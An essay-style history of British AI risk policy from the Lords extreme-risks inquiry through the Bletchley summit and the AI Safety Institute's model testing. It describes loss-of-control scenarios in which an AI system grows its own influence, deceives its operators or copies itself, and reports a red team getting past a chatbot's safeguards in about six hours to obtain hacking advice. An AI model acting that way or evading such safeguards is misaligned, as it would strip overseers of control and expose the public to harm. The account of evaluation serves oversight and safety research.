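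Brian and Hilton credited the group with two successes in risk planning: the creation of a Lords select committee on the subject, and a government promise, in the March 2021 review of foreign and security policy, to re-examine how it assessed risks. Hilton had written a paper on risk management, and the Deputy National Security Adviser sent him a letter saying that his work had contributed to the review. The letter is better evidence than the group's own estimate that it deserved 85 per cent of the credit. Brian and Hilton were reporting to their funders, though they admitted that officials might already have planned to do what they were asking for.

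### The Lords inquiry and its session on technology

Rees himself proposed the Lords inquiry into risk assessment and risk planning, according to the House of Lords' *Decisions document* (2020). It was one of 24 proposals that year, the Senior Deputy Speaker told the House of Lords (2020). The APPG may have helped the proposal succeed, but Rees needed little prompting to make it, because he had written about such dangers for years.

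The House appointed the committee in October 2020, with Lord Arbuthnot as chair. Its members included Rees; Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords inquiry into AI; and Lord Browne, a visiting researcher at CSER. The existential risk researchers who had come before the Commons committee as outsiders in 2016 now had colleagues on this one.

On 13 January 2021 the committee heard from four witnesses on technology. Simon Beard worked at CSER and Stephen Cave ran the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both at Cambridge. Caroline Gorski led a data unit at Rolls-Royce, and John Thornhill was the innovation editor of the *Financial Times*.

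The government's risk assessment covered two digital dangers, cyberattacks and disinformation. According to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Cave thought it would be wrong to add AI as one more item on the list. He compared AI with the steam engine. A committee on its risks 200 years earlier might have worried about explosions and hands caught in the gears, but it would have missed the industrialisation of warfare, the rapid growth of cities and the rise of communism and fascism.

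Cave wanted planners to begin with the outcomes they most wished to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and to ask how AI could make each more likely. A mob had stormed the US Capitol the week before, and he blamed online disinformation for feeding the movement behind it. He asked peers to imagine that movement if driverless lorries had also put a few million drivers out of work.

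Cave's method suits a general technology that does much of its harm by making other problems worse. It seems less suited to loss of control, where the AI system would itself be the problem, because a planner who starts from familiar disasters might never think of that risk.

Beard argued that the assessment's approach came from national security. It covered only the immediate future, treated risks as events that strike from outside, and gave far more attention to attacks than to weaknesses in whole systems. Few outsiders could check it because it was classified. He added that when the Ministry of Defence bought new technologies, it assessed their risks only under current conditions and did not consider how they would interact with the technologies of 10 or 30 years later.

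Gorski told peers that safety was about harm to people or the planet, including psychological and political harm, so it mattered as much for YouTube as for Tesla. Most witnesses in 2016 had called a machine safe if it worked as its makers intended. Gorski said this was only trustworthiness, and that a trustworthy system could be "reliably nefarious". She thought public discussion of AI was not yet mature enough to deal with safety properly.

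The witnesses said very little about existential risk from AI. Thornhill mentioned that experts were divided on it, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks on opposite sides, but nobody pursued the point. Even Rees asked about cyberattacks. Beard, an existential risk researcher, spent more of his time on food supplies, pandemics and forecasting methods. When the committee asked for a single recommendation, he said engineers should treat safety as part of building AI, just as his father had built bridges without calling them "non-collapsing bridges".

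### AGI in the National AI Strategy

The National AI Strategy of September 2021 went further than these witnesses, stating that the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. Three years earlier, the Lords AI committee had described the real risks of AI as mundane.

The strategy made the Office for AI, a small government unit, responsible for coordinating departments' assessments of long-term risks, and promised closer monitoring of progress in AI. These commitments were to study the danger and placed no duties on the companies that might create it. The white paper of March 2023 added no such duties, and ministers did not change their approach until later that year.

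It is hard to tell who was responsible for the passage on AGI. Brian and Hilton, who published their impact report a month after the strategy, did not list the passage among the APPG's successes, although they said they had advised civil servants. They also reported that Penny Mordaunt, then the minister responsible for resilience, had mentioned the work of CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute in a speech that year. The researchers' ideas were evidently reaching ministers, but this does not show that those ideas led to the passage.

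### What the committee recommended

*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, the House of Lords committee's December 2021 report, defined an extreme risk as a high-impact event that would do widespread damage to society and keep the government from meeting its strategic aims. The definition has no minimum probability, so AI could qualify even if a catastrophe was very unlikely.

Covid-19 had shown that planners could foresee a type of disaster and still prepare for the wrong version of it. In 2017 they estimated that pandemic flu could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain, but that a new infectious disease, such as a coronavirus, might kill up to 100. By January 2023, when the House of Lords (2023) debated the committee's report, the coronavirus had killed about 211,000.

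The committee found that the government's method was biased against unlikely but very damaging events, partly because it looked only two years ahead. Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told peers that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". A research programme at the Alan Turing Institute also wanted planners to consider the "velocity" of a risk, because some risks, particularly technological ones, can become likely very quickly.

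The committee's main proposals on assessment were:

- planners should look five years ahead and review each risk annually, or more often if it is changing fast;
- they should add a 15-year assessment for chronic risks, unlikely risks and the most serious ones;
- they should prepare several scenarios where a risk could take different forms, including some in which one failure sets off others;
- they should compare the damage with the country's vulnerability as well as with the likelihood;
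- the government should publish the less sensitive version of its assessment, except where this would directly endanger national security.

Peers also wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer, to audit the government's plans. Each department was responsible for preparing for its own risks, and the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated them had no power to audit their work.

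None of these proposals was specific to AI, but several would have made it easier to account for AI. For instance, the government had just set up an office to scan for emerging technologies but had no plans to use its findings in the risk assessment.

The committee also recommended sorting risks by how to manage them, using categories devised by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. He compared a nuclear accident to the sword of Damocles, because it is unlikely but would be very damaging. He used the name Pythia, after the oracle at Delphi, for risks whose likelihood and damage are both highly uncertain. Non-aligned AGI seems to belong in the Pythia category, since experts disagree about both its probability and its effects. Planners would need to learn more about the probability of such a risk before they could rely on a score for it.

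By the time ministers sent their reply, the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, the committee no longer existed.

### How the National Risk Register treats AI

The government ranks dangers in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a simpler version, the National Risk Register. As the House of Lords committee explained, the department responsible for a risk first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which lies between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Independent experts review the scenario, and it receives scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. In the 2019 assessment, each extra point of likelihood meant the event was ten times as probable within two years, and each extra point of impact meant ten times as much damage. Planners then placed the risks on a grid.

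The impact score combines several kinds of harm, such as deaths, economic damage, disruption to essential services and environmental damage. Sir John Beddington, a former Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that averaging them did not produce a meaningful figure. An event that kills many people but does little environmental damage may look milder than it is.

This method works for acute risks, which are sudden emergencies such as floods or terrorist attacks. Chronic risks, such as antimicrobial resistance, build up slowly and may never produce a single event to score. The 2023 edition of the register classed AI as a chronic risk and did not place it on the grid. In 2025 the government covered chronic risks, including AI, in a separate analysis.

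There is a good case for treating AI as a chronic risk. Its effects are spread across many parts of life, as Cave had argued, and if a criminal uses AI in a cyberattack, planners can still score the acute emergency as a cyberattack. But an AI system that escaped human control might itself cause a sudden disaster. If AI appears only as a chronic risk, nobody has to write a worst-case scenario for that disaster or estimate how likely it is.

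### A worked example

Suppose planners did score such a disaster. In this invented example, a rare disaster has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing a million people, and a smaller one has a 10 per cent chance of killing 500. The expected death toll is the chance multiplied by the number of deaths.

The scores below are based on deaths alone, the tenfold steps of the 2019 assessment, and the assumption that planners give the smaller disaster a 4 on both scales.

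| | Rare disaster | Smaller disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.1% | 10% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 50 |
| Likelihood score | 2 | 4 |
| Impact score if the scale had no top | about 7.3 | 4 |
| Impact score on the five-point scale | 5 | 4 |

The rare disaster is a hundred times less likely than the smaller one, so it scores two points lower for likelihood. It would kill 2,000 times as many people, which should add about 3.3 points for damage. Because each point stands for a factor of ten, adding the two scores is equivalent to multiplying chance by damage. If the scale had no maximum, the rare disaster would total 9.3 and the smaller one 8. That gap of 1.3 points corresponds to the true 20-to-1 ratio between the expected death tolls.

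But the impact scale stops at 5, so the rare disaster totals only 7. It now looks ten times less serious than the smaller one, when it is really 20 times more serious, an error of a factor of 200. The cap also hides the difference between a catastrophe and an existential disaster, because an event that killed 10,000 people and one that killed everybody in the country would both score 5.

The bottom of the likelihood scale has the opposite effect, making the remotest dangers look more likely than they are. In this example, an event with one chance in 10,000 would score 1, and so would an event with one chance in a billion. Vallance warned decision-makers not to take their priorities directly from the grid. Still, a minister who glances at it will see the smaller disaster rated as more likely and only one step lower in impact.

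### Why planners use such scales

Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the two-year horizon. He told the committee that planners can describe a risk in more detail over a short period and become less certain about its direction over a longer one. The scenarios are also meant as planning tools, not forecasts. Planners look for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of power, and prepare general plans for them. For that purpose it may not matter much whether a disaster would kill 50,000 people or a million, because either would overwhelm the emergency services.

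Planners also have little reliable evidence about rare events. The committee noted that an estimate of likelihood may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, especially for deliberate events. A finer scale could give a false impression of precision, and any figure for an AI catastrophe would be largely guesswork. But this uncertainty can also be a reason to take the danger seriously. If the true chance of the rare disaster were 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, its expected toll would still be 100, twice that of the smaller disaster.

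Another reason for restraint is that nobody can plan for everything. The classified assessment listed about 130 risks in 2019, and the public register had 38 in 2020. Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser, doubted that the register was much help in deciding where to spend money. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, said many dangers were impossible to anticipate and wanted the country to be able to cope with whatever happened.

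General resilience would help after a cyberattack or a pandemic in which AI had played a part. It would be much less useful if people had permanently lost control of an AI system, because the recovery plans depend on people still being in charge. Protection against that danger depends almost entirely on prevention. Sir Mark Walport, another former Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that officials used the risk assessment fairly effectively for responding to emergencies and recovering from them, but only "variably" for decisions about preventing them.

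## Frontier AI: how the government changed course in 2023

In the spring of 2023 British ministers treated an AI catastrophe much as the emergency planners did, as a remote possibility to monitor. By November they had hosted an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI and founded an institute to test the most capable models, which they called "frontier AI". They still thought the worst outcomes unlikely and did not want to legislate. But they now accepted that an unlikely disaster could justify early work if it would be bad enough, as the Lords committee on risk planning had argued in 2021. They had also begun to look for danger in the models themselves, as well as in how people used them.

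### The definition and its gaps

*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, defined the term as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many different kinds of work and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. In October 2023 these were mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Developers train these models to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, then train them further to behave as users expect.

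A frontier model must be general and among the best. "Foundation model" is a wider term, for any model that learns from very large amounts of data and that people can adapt to many tasks, however capable it is. Most frontier models are foundation models, according to the glossary that the UK government published before the summit. A foundation model stops being a frontier model once newer ones overtake it.

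Frontier AI is defined by comparison with other models rather than with people, as AGI is, so there is always a frontier whether or not AGI arrives. The frontier models of 2023 were far from AGI. When programmers connected them to web browsers and other tools so that they could act on their own, the models often got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial step. The relative standard was convenient for ministers because they could have the leading models tested without first deciding whether AGI was possible.

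Focusing on the frontier also has a drawback. Suppose that a leading model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Two years later, better models have overtaken it, but it is as dangerous as before and probably easier to obtain. In *Future risks of frontier AI*, an annex to the discussion paper, UK government officials thought open-source models would almost certainly keep improving behind the frontier. Anyone can copy such a model and, according to the main paper, remove its safety features fairly cheaply.

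The table below applies the definition and the government's diagram of the summit's planned scope to five cases, the last of which is invented.

| System | Frontier AI? | Within the summit's scope? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in October 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| An older language model that others have overtaken | No | No |
| AlphaGo, which only plays Go | No | No |
| A narrow tool for designing biological agents | No | Yes, if its capabilities are dangerous |
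| A program that wrongly picks out benefit claimants from one ethnic group | No | No |

The biological tool does not meet the definition because it does only one kind of task. Officials still added such tools to the summit's agenda because the danger may come from combining them with frontier models. A frontier model can give instructions to a specialised tool, so that people who could not use the tool alone can do so.

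They made no such exception for the benefits program. A government department might use it to choose claims for fraud checks, and it might choose people from one minority far too often. A test for dangerous capabilities would never find this harm, because the program is not capable of much and the harm comes from poor data and the authority the department has given it. If the department replaced the program with a frontier model that had the same bias, the harm would fall within the definition, though nothing would have changed for the claimants.

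### The white paper of March 2023

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, proposed to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, explained in her foreword that a chatbot summarising a long article presents very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. Under this approach, a program used in the benefits system would have been an obvious concern, while a powerful model with no particular use would hardly have been one.

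Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

The principles would have no legal force at first. Ministers expected to make regulators take account of them later, when Parliament had time, but would drop the idea if the voluntary system worked well enough.

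Ministers recognised that foundation models did not fit this scheme. A large language model has so many uses that no single regulator was likely to be responsible for it, and a defect in the model could quickly affect every product built on it. Researchers did not agree on how the models worked or what they could do. Ministers nevertheless thought it would be "premature" to regulate foundation models specifically. They argued that placing too much responsibility on developers would hamper innovation, since other companies might use the models in many different ways. They did suggest measuring the computing power that developers used in training, and asked the public for its views on this. One possibility was a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

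Long-term risk appears in a box about risk assessment. Ministers promised a central unit to monitor risks that crossed the boundaries between regulators. It would cover "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from AGI and AI risks to biosecurity. In the same box, ministers said that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating a certain amount of risk.

A member of a Cambridge programme run jointly by CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence called the passage encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on it. But like the commitments in the 2021 strategy, the unit placed no duties on the companies, and it could only monitor the risks and advise ministers.

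### The Taskforce

The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March and gave it an initial £100 million on 24 April. The April announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about growth. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own "sovereign" capability in foundation models and to use them widely in public services. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public procurement, with the first trials in public services within six months. They also quoted research suggesting that widespread adoption could triple national productivity growth.

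Safety was part of the plan from the beginning. Donelan called safety the greatest capability the country could develop. Her main reason was that businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the research agency ARIA, was to advise on the Taskforce until it had a chair.

On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and voluntary steps that the companies were considering. The companies agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* described this as Sunak's first public acknowledgement of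 the danger. His government had used the phrase "existential risks" two months earlier in a box in a white paper, but a joint statement by the prime minister and the three executives carried far more weight.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI, became chair of the Taskforce in June. The government's 18 June announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, still mentions growth, but it makes safety research a key focus of the months before a global summit in Britain that autumn. Hogarth said AI safety had been short of resources while AI's abilities had accelerated. By then, the companies had promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models.

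Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies he would now be examining. He agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth told the newspaper that selling had been expensive but right. The sale dealt with his most obvious conflict of interest, though it left open whether his general outlook suited the job.

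On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name in its first progress report. To explain the change, Hogarth said that a system approaching human ability at writing software could increase the threat of cyberattacks, and one that gets better at modelling biology could increase the threat from biological weapons. He wanted a neutral body to test for such abilities, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework".

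When Hogarth arrived in June, his department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of such experience between them, and by the end of October they had 150, according to his second progress report (Hogarth, 2023). Total years of experience is a crude measure, but the government could now examine a model without relying entirely on the company that had made it.

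Ministers told both Houses in September that the new name reflected the Taskforce's role in evaluating systems that might threaten public safety and global security. Their statement, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023), also confirmed that the central risk unit promised in March now existed. The Taskforce was still supposed to strengthen British AI and find uses for it in public services. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that in November the government left those jobs with the department and gave safety research to the new Institute. The project had begun mainly as a way to spread foundation models, but in a little over six months its main purpose had become testing them.

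### The discussion paper and Sunak's speech

The government published its discussion paper on frontier AI just before the summit. It drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. Officials stressed that it was not government policy. They grouped the risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and spent much of the paper explaining why nobody could be sure what the next models would do.

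Developers had increased the computing power they used to train AI systems by a factor of 55 million in ten years. Each year, better algorithms also roughly halved the computing power needed for the same performance. Researchers could predict quite well how much these increases would improve a model's ability to guess the next word, but not which practical skills it would gain as a result. Some skills surprised even the developers, and users discovered them only after the model's release.

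There was no reliable way to test a finished model. Officials described safety testing as ad hoc, with no established standards or scientific basis. Developers could not determine a model's goals from the billions of numbers inside it, and no set of test questions could cover every situation it might encounter. A model might also gain abilities after passing its tests if someone found a better way to prompt it or connected it to new tools.

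Officials were cautious in judging how much harm the models could already do. They wrote that language models could give laboratory instructions tailored to the user, which might help someone make a weapon. But it was unclear whether the models helped more than a web search would, because studies had not yet controlled for this.

Officials described two ways that people could lose control of AI. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better than human judgement, and then find it too difficult to take them back. Or an AI system might try to increase its own influence, either because a malicious person had told it to or because its training had given it goals that nobody intended. Officials judged that existing models were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind.

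Officials also gave an economic reason for concern. An AI company bears only part of the cost if its product harms society, just as a factory bears only part of the cost of its carbon emissions, so it has too little incentive to prevent the harm. A company that takes more care than its rivals may also fall behind them. This is a familiar argument for regulation, but officials concluded only that the risks needed more research. They wrote that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust that would permanently deny people the benefits of AI. The government still aimed to encourage adoption, as it had in March.

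Sunak opened his speech at the Royal Society on 26 October by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and describing a project he had seen that morning at Moorfields Eye Hospital (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He then warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that terrorists, fraudsters and child abusers could exploit it (Jersey Evening Post, *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics*, 2023). He also quoted a statement from earlier in the year in which hundreds of AI experts ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

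In a 2023 speech on AI, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke of people "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought "Dr Doom" would be a fitting nickname for him at moments like this. The speech as a whole was more reassuring. Sunak said the risks were nothing to lose sleep over (Computer Weekly, *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*). He announced the AI Safety Institute and called for a global panel of experts (The Independent, *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics*, 2023). Asked about regulation, he said there should be no rush (City AM, *Rishi Sunak*).

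A week later the government described loss of control as the "most unlikely but extreme risk" that the Institute would study. This was nearly the same judgement it had made in March, when it called the risk from AGI high impact but low probability. Ministers seem to have decided that an unlikely catastrophe deserved more work, not that it had become much more likely.

### The Bletchley summit

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked as codebreakers. The prime minister said there could be no more fitting place (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). The organisers limited attendance to about 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and the Taskforce opened the event with demonstrations of its research.

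According to the AI Safety Institute, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration and agreed that AI "poses significant risks". The EU also signed. The signatories warned of serious harm, intentional or not, from the most capable models, and acknowledged present concerns such as bias and privacy. The American and Chinese governments were competing over the technology, so getting both to sign was an achievement, though it helped that the declaration didn't oblige either to do anything in particular.

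On the second day, at a session attended by the heads of leading AI companies, governments and companies agreed to collaborate on safety testing, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Britain's contribution was the Institute, which would test new models before and after their release. It would first prepare tests for the powerful models that companies expected to release in 2024, including open-source ones. The same day, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a Lords committee about the Institute's functions.

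The companies had good reason to welcome the Institute, which could find faults in their models and give them some official credibility but had no legal power to stop a release. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all praised it. So did Nick Clegg of Meta, though he asked for ways to deal with AI's current problems as well as risks from "technology that does not yet exist".

The British and American governments also agreed that their institutes would work together, and Britain made a similar agreement with Singapore. South Korea agreed to host another summit the following year. The Lords AI committee got the global summit it had asked for in 2018, but ministers devoted most of it to the kind of danger the committee had set aside.

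### The people the summit left out

Civil-society organisations complained in an open letter to Sunak that the summit had left out the people AI was already harming. Those people might include the claimants in the example above, or workers managed by a program they could not question. Experts quoted by Computer Weekly similarly objected that the government was focusing too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on AI's existing harms.

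These are separate complaints, one about which risks the summit discussed and the other about who attended. The organisers could have invited representatives of affected workers to a meeting about loss of control, or held a meeting about bias with only governments and companies present.

The UK government had already explained in its introduction to the summit why it was keeping the event narrow. It said it did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought that bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already dealing with them internationally and that its white paper would deal with them at home. It wanted the summit to add to this work without repeating it. It also argued that a two-day discussion had to be small to be useful. Others could contribute through events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society, or put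 questions to Clifford and Donelan on social media. Donelan had also met a cross-section of civil-society groups.

The case for a narrow agenda was reasonable. Several international bodies were working on bias and privacy, but hardly any government had looked closely at the most capable models. A summit covering every harm from AI would probably have achieved little on any of them.

But the white paper offered less protection than the reference to it suggested, because in March ministers had declined to give its principles legal force. A claimant wrongly accused of fraud by a biased program could not rely on those principles in court, and would have to hope that an existing law or regulator covered her case. Ministers had left present harms to a voluntary domestic scheme while giving future ones a summit, an institute and the prime minister's time. The summit did not necessarily make the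 claimant worse off, but she had reason to think that the government cared less about her problem.

The answer on participation was not very convincing either. Three of the four partners for the official events were learned or research institutions, and the fourth represented technology companies. Someone who loses her job to a machine is unlikely to make her case at the Royal Society. The organisers could have given a few of the 100 places to people with direct experience of harm without making the discussion larger.

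### Explanations for the change

ChatGPT is the simplest explanation for the government's change of course. After OpenAI released it in November 2022, millions of people discovered for themselves that a machine could write fluently about almost anything. This helps to explain why ministers became so interested in AI in 2023 and not in 2021, when their strategy had already mentioned the risk from AGI. When they introduced foundation models to the public in April 2023, they used ChatGPT and Bard as examples.

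ChatGPT's release does not explain why the government became interested in safety. The white paper came out four months later and discussed large language models at some length, but concluded that it was too early to regulate them. The Taskforce was at first meant to ensure that Britain benefited from these models. If ChatGPT had been the main cause, safety should have become a priority before the summer.

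The timing fits the laboratories' warnings better. Three weeks after the Downing Street meeting, the Taskforce had a new chair and safety research was its immediate priority. Sunak thought the meeting was important. Three years later, he recalled the three executives telling him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, with profound implications for jobs and national security. The article reprinted in The Star traces the Institute's origin to that meeting.

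This account calls for some caution because it relies partly on a politician's memory of the origin of something he is proud of, and the Taskforce already had its funding and its interest in safety before the meeting. The executives were also not the only people giving warnings. By the time the CLTR, a think tank that works on extreme risks, sent its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) to the white paper's consultation, concern about society-wide risks had already grown since March. Still, a prime minister would find it hard to dismiss a danger as science fiction when the people building the technology had just told him they were worried about it.

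Some people suspect that such warnings are advertising, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. That may have been one motive, but the companies could also have been sincere, and their motives did not determine whether the danger was real. Officials do not seem to have simply accepted the companies' view of themselves, since they recognised that companies might lack incentives to be careful.

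Diplomatic ambition also played a part. In her foreword to the white paper, Donelan wrote that Britain, having left the EU, was free to adopt an approach that would make it an "AI superpower". In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) read the policy as an attempt to diverge from the EU's proposed AI law. In May the government said that Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion of safety measures, and by June it was planning the summit.

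Ambition explains why ministers wanted a summit, but it doesn't fully explain their choice of subject, because a government that only wanted to lead could have held one on bias or jobs. Ambition may still have influenced the choice indirectly. The EU and other international bodies had already started work on those problems, while no government had taken the lead on the dangers of the most advanced models, so a country that wanted to be first would naturally prefer that subject. This is a guess about ministers' reasoning, though it fits their insistence that the summit should not duplicate work elsewhere.

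Researchers and advisers concerned with long-term risk had been making much the same case to Parliament since 2016, with little effect on policy until 2021 and not much even then. Their work alone cannot explain why the government changed course when it did. But when ministers suddenly wanted to know what might go wrong with advanced AI and how to test for it, these researchers had answers ready from years of work on the question.

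Some critics went further and claimed that one school of thought had captured the government's policy. They meant the network of researchers and donors, many connected with effective altruism, who prioritise threats to humanity's survival over AI's more ordinary harms.

The Taskforce's appointments give the charge some support. Its advisory board included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Its first partners included ARC Evals, which tested models for catastrophic risks and was part of the research centre Christiano had co-founded, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction that Sunak quoted in October. Several of the Taskforce's researchers came from similar organisations. Hogarth also credited Rajkumar, who had been the department's only expert in the spring, with influencing many of its efforts on frontier safety.

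But most of these people arrived after the change had begun. Ministers made safety research the Taskforce's focus in June, and Hogarth announced the advisory board only in September. The board may well have affected what the Taskforce tested, but it can hardly have caused the decision to start testing. Clifford and Rajkumar, who were there by April, could have had more influence on that decision.

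The funding provides little evidence for the charge. Donors from the effective altruism movement had supported the APPG for Future Generations, but the government funded the Taskforce with public money, under the usual Treasury spending controls.

The other appointments are the best evidence against the charge of capture. Three of the board's seven members were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a fourth was a practising doctor. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, led the work on cybersecurity at a partner company, and the Collective Intelligence Project helped to design tests for social harms. The panel that commented on the discussion paper included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about exaggerated claims for AI. Many of the people said to have captured policy wanted binding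 rules for the companies, but they did not get any.

The researchers on long-term risk had a large influence on what the government studied but much less on what it was willing to require, so "capture" is too strong a word. The critics had a stronger case when they complained that nobody on the advisory board represented workers, benefit claimants or other people likely to be affected by bad automated decisions.

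## The AI Safety Institute and the testing of models

The Institute's mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". In her foreword to the UK government's founding paper, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and admitted that progress had come as a surprise. The mission suited a government that did not yet know which dangers were real, because it is useful to learn early what a new model can do, whether or not the model proves dangerous. But the mission did not extend to stopping dangers, and a government may foresee one and still be unable to stop it.

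Ministers gave the Institute the job of evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic research on making them safe, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The government had also asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and the Institute would house the report's secretariat.

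The Taskforce's researchers became the Institute's first staff, Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the advisory board kept its role. The Institute also received priority access to a £300 million network of supercomputers. The science department kept the Taskforce's work on promoting AI, as Markson reported, so the people who tested the models no longer had to promote them, though both groups still answered to the same secretary of state.

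### A tester without a veto

Ministers wrote that the Institute "is not a regulator". It would not set rules, give its evaluations a pass mark, certify any model as safe or take responsibility for a model's release.

An AI company decides for itself whether to give the AI Safety Institute a model, when to release it and what to do about any faults. If the Institute's researchers find a serious fault the day before a launch, they can tell the company and ministers, but the company can go ahead anyway. By contrast, a company that wants to sell a new drug in Britain must first convince the medicines regulator that the drug works and is safe enough. Delay costs the company money, so it has good reason to provide the evidence.

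There were good reasons not to give the institute a veto at the start. The tests were still unreliable, as ministers acknowledged, so a certificate of safety could have given people false confidence. Companies may also be more willing to disclose problems to a body that cannot punish them. The drawback is that the company or the government decides how much effect a test result has.

The founding paper gave two main reasons why a government should do this work. The companies that made the leading models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require secret knowledge. For example, an examiner has to know a good deal about a weapon to judge whether a chatbot's advice about it would work, and governments do not readily share that knowledge with companies.

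### How an evaluation works

A pre-release evaluation begins when a developer gives the Institute access to a model. The researchers can question the model and set it tasks, but they are not told how the company trained it, according to The Star. This makes some results harder to interpret. If a model solves a difficult problem, for example, the researchers may not know whether it reasoned its way to the answer or had been trained on something very similar.

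They then choose which danger to look for. The founding paper listed four areas:

- abilities that could help a malicious person, for instance in cybercrime or in acquiring weapons;
- harm to society, including bias, manipulation and loss of privacy;
- weaknesses in a model's safeguards and security;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators, copying itself or helping to build more powerful systems.

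Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and by May 2026 it was concentrating on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour.

Next, the researchers turn the danger into a task they can score, because a question like "Could this model help criminals break into a company?" is too vague to test. They can build a simulated company network, give the model a goal inside it and record how far it gets. They run many of their tests with Inspect, software that the Institute wrote and made freely available. According to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, also use it. Shared software makes it easier for two institutes to check each other's results.

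A score means little to a minister without a comparison, so the researchers also estimate how long the task would take a person. One of their simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. This comparison is easy to understand, but it can understate the danger because an expert's working hours are limited, while someone with enough computing power can run many copies of a model at once.

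The safeguards that make a released model refuse dangerous requests need their own tests, in which the Institute's "red team" tries to get round them as an attacker would. To find out what a model can do, researchers may ask the developer to switch the safeguards off. Both results are needed to judge the risk, because a model that could do great harm may still be a serious risk if someone defeats its strong safeguards, and weak safeguards matter much less on a model with no dangerous capabilities.

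The researchers report the faults they find to the developer, which tries to fix them and tells the Institute what it has done. They also work with the national security agencies. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that testing had identified many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. Outsiders cannot easily check such claims, because the Institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

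As a last step, the Institute publishes some of its work. Describing exactly how a safeguard failed would help the next attacker, so some secrecy is sensible. But it also means the public mostly has to trust the Institute's judgement about what to leave out.

### What the tests have found

The Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In spring 2026 its red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. The Institute has also found, in published research on persuasion, that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

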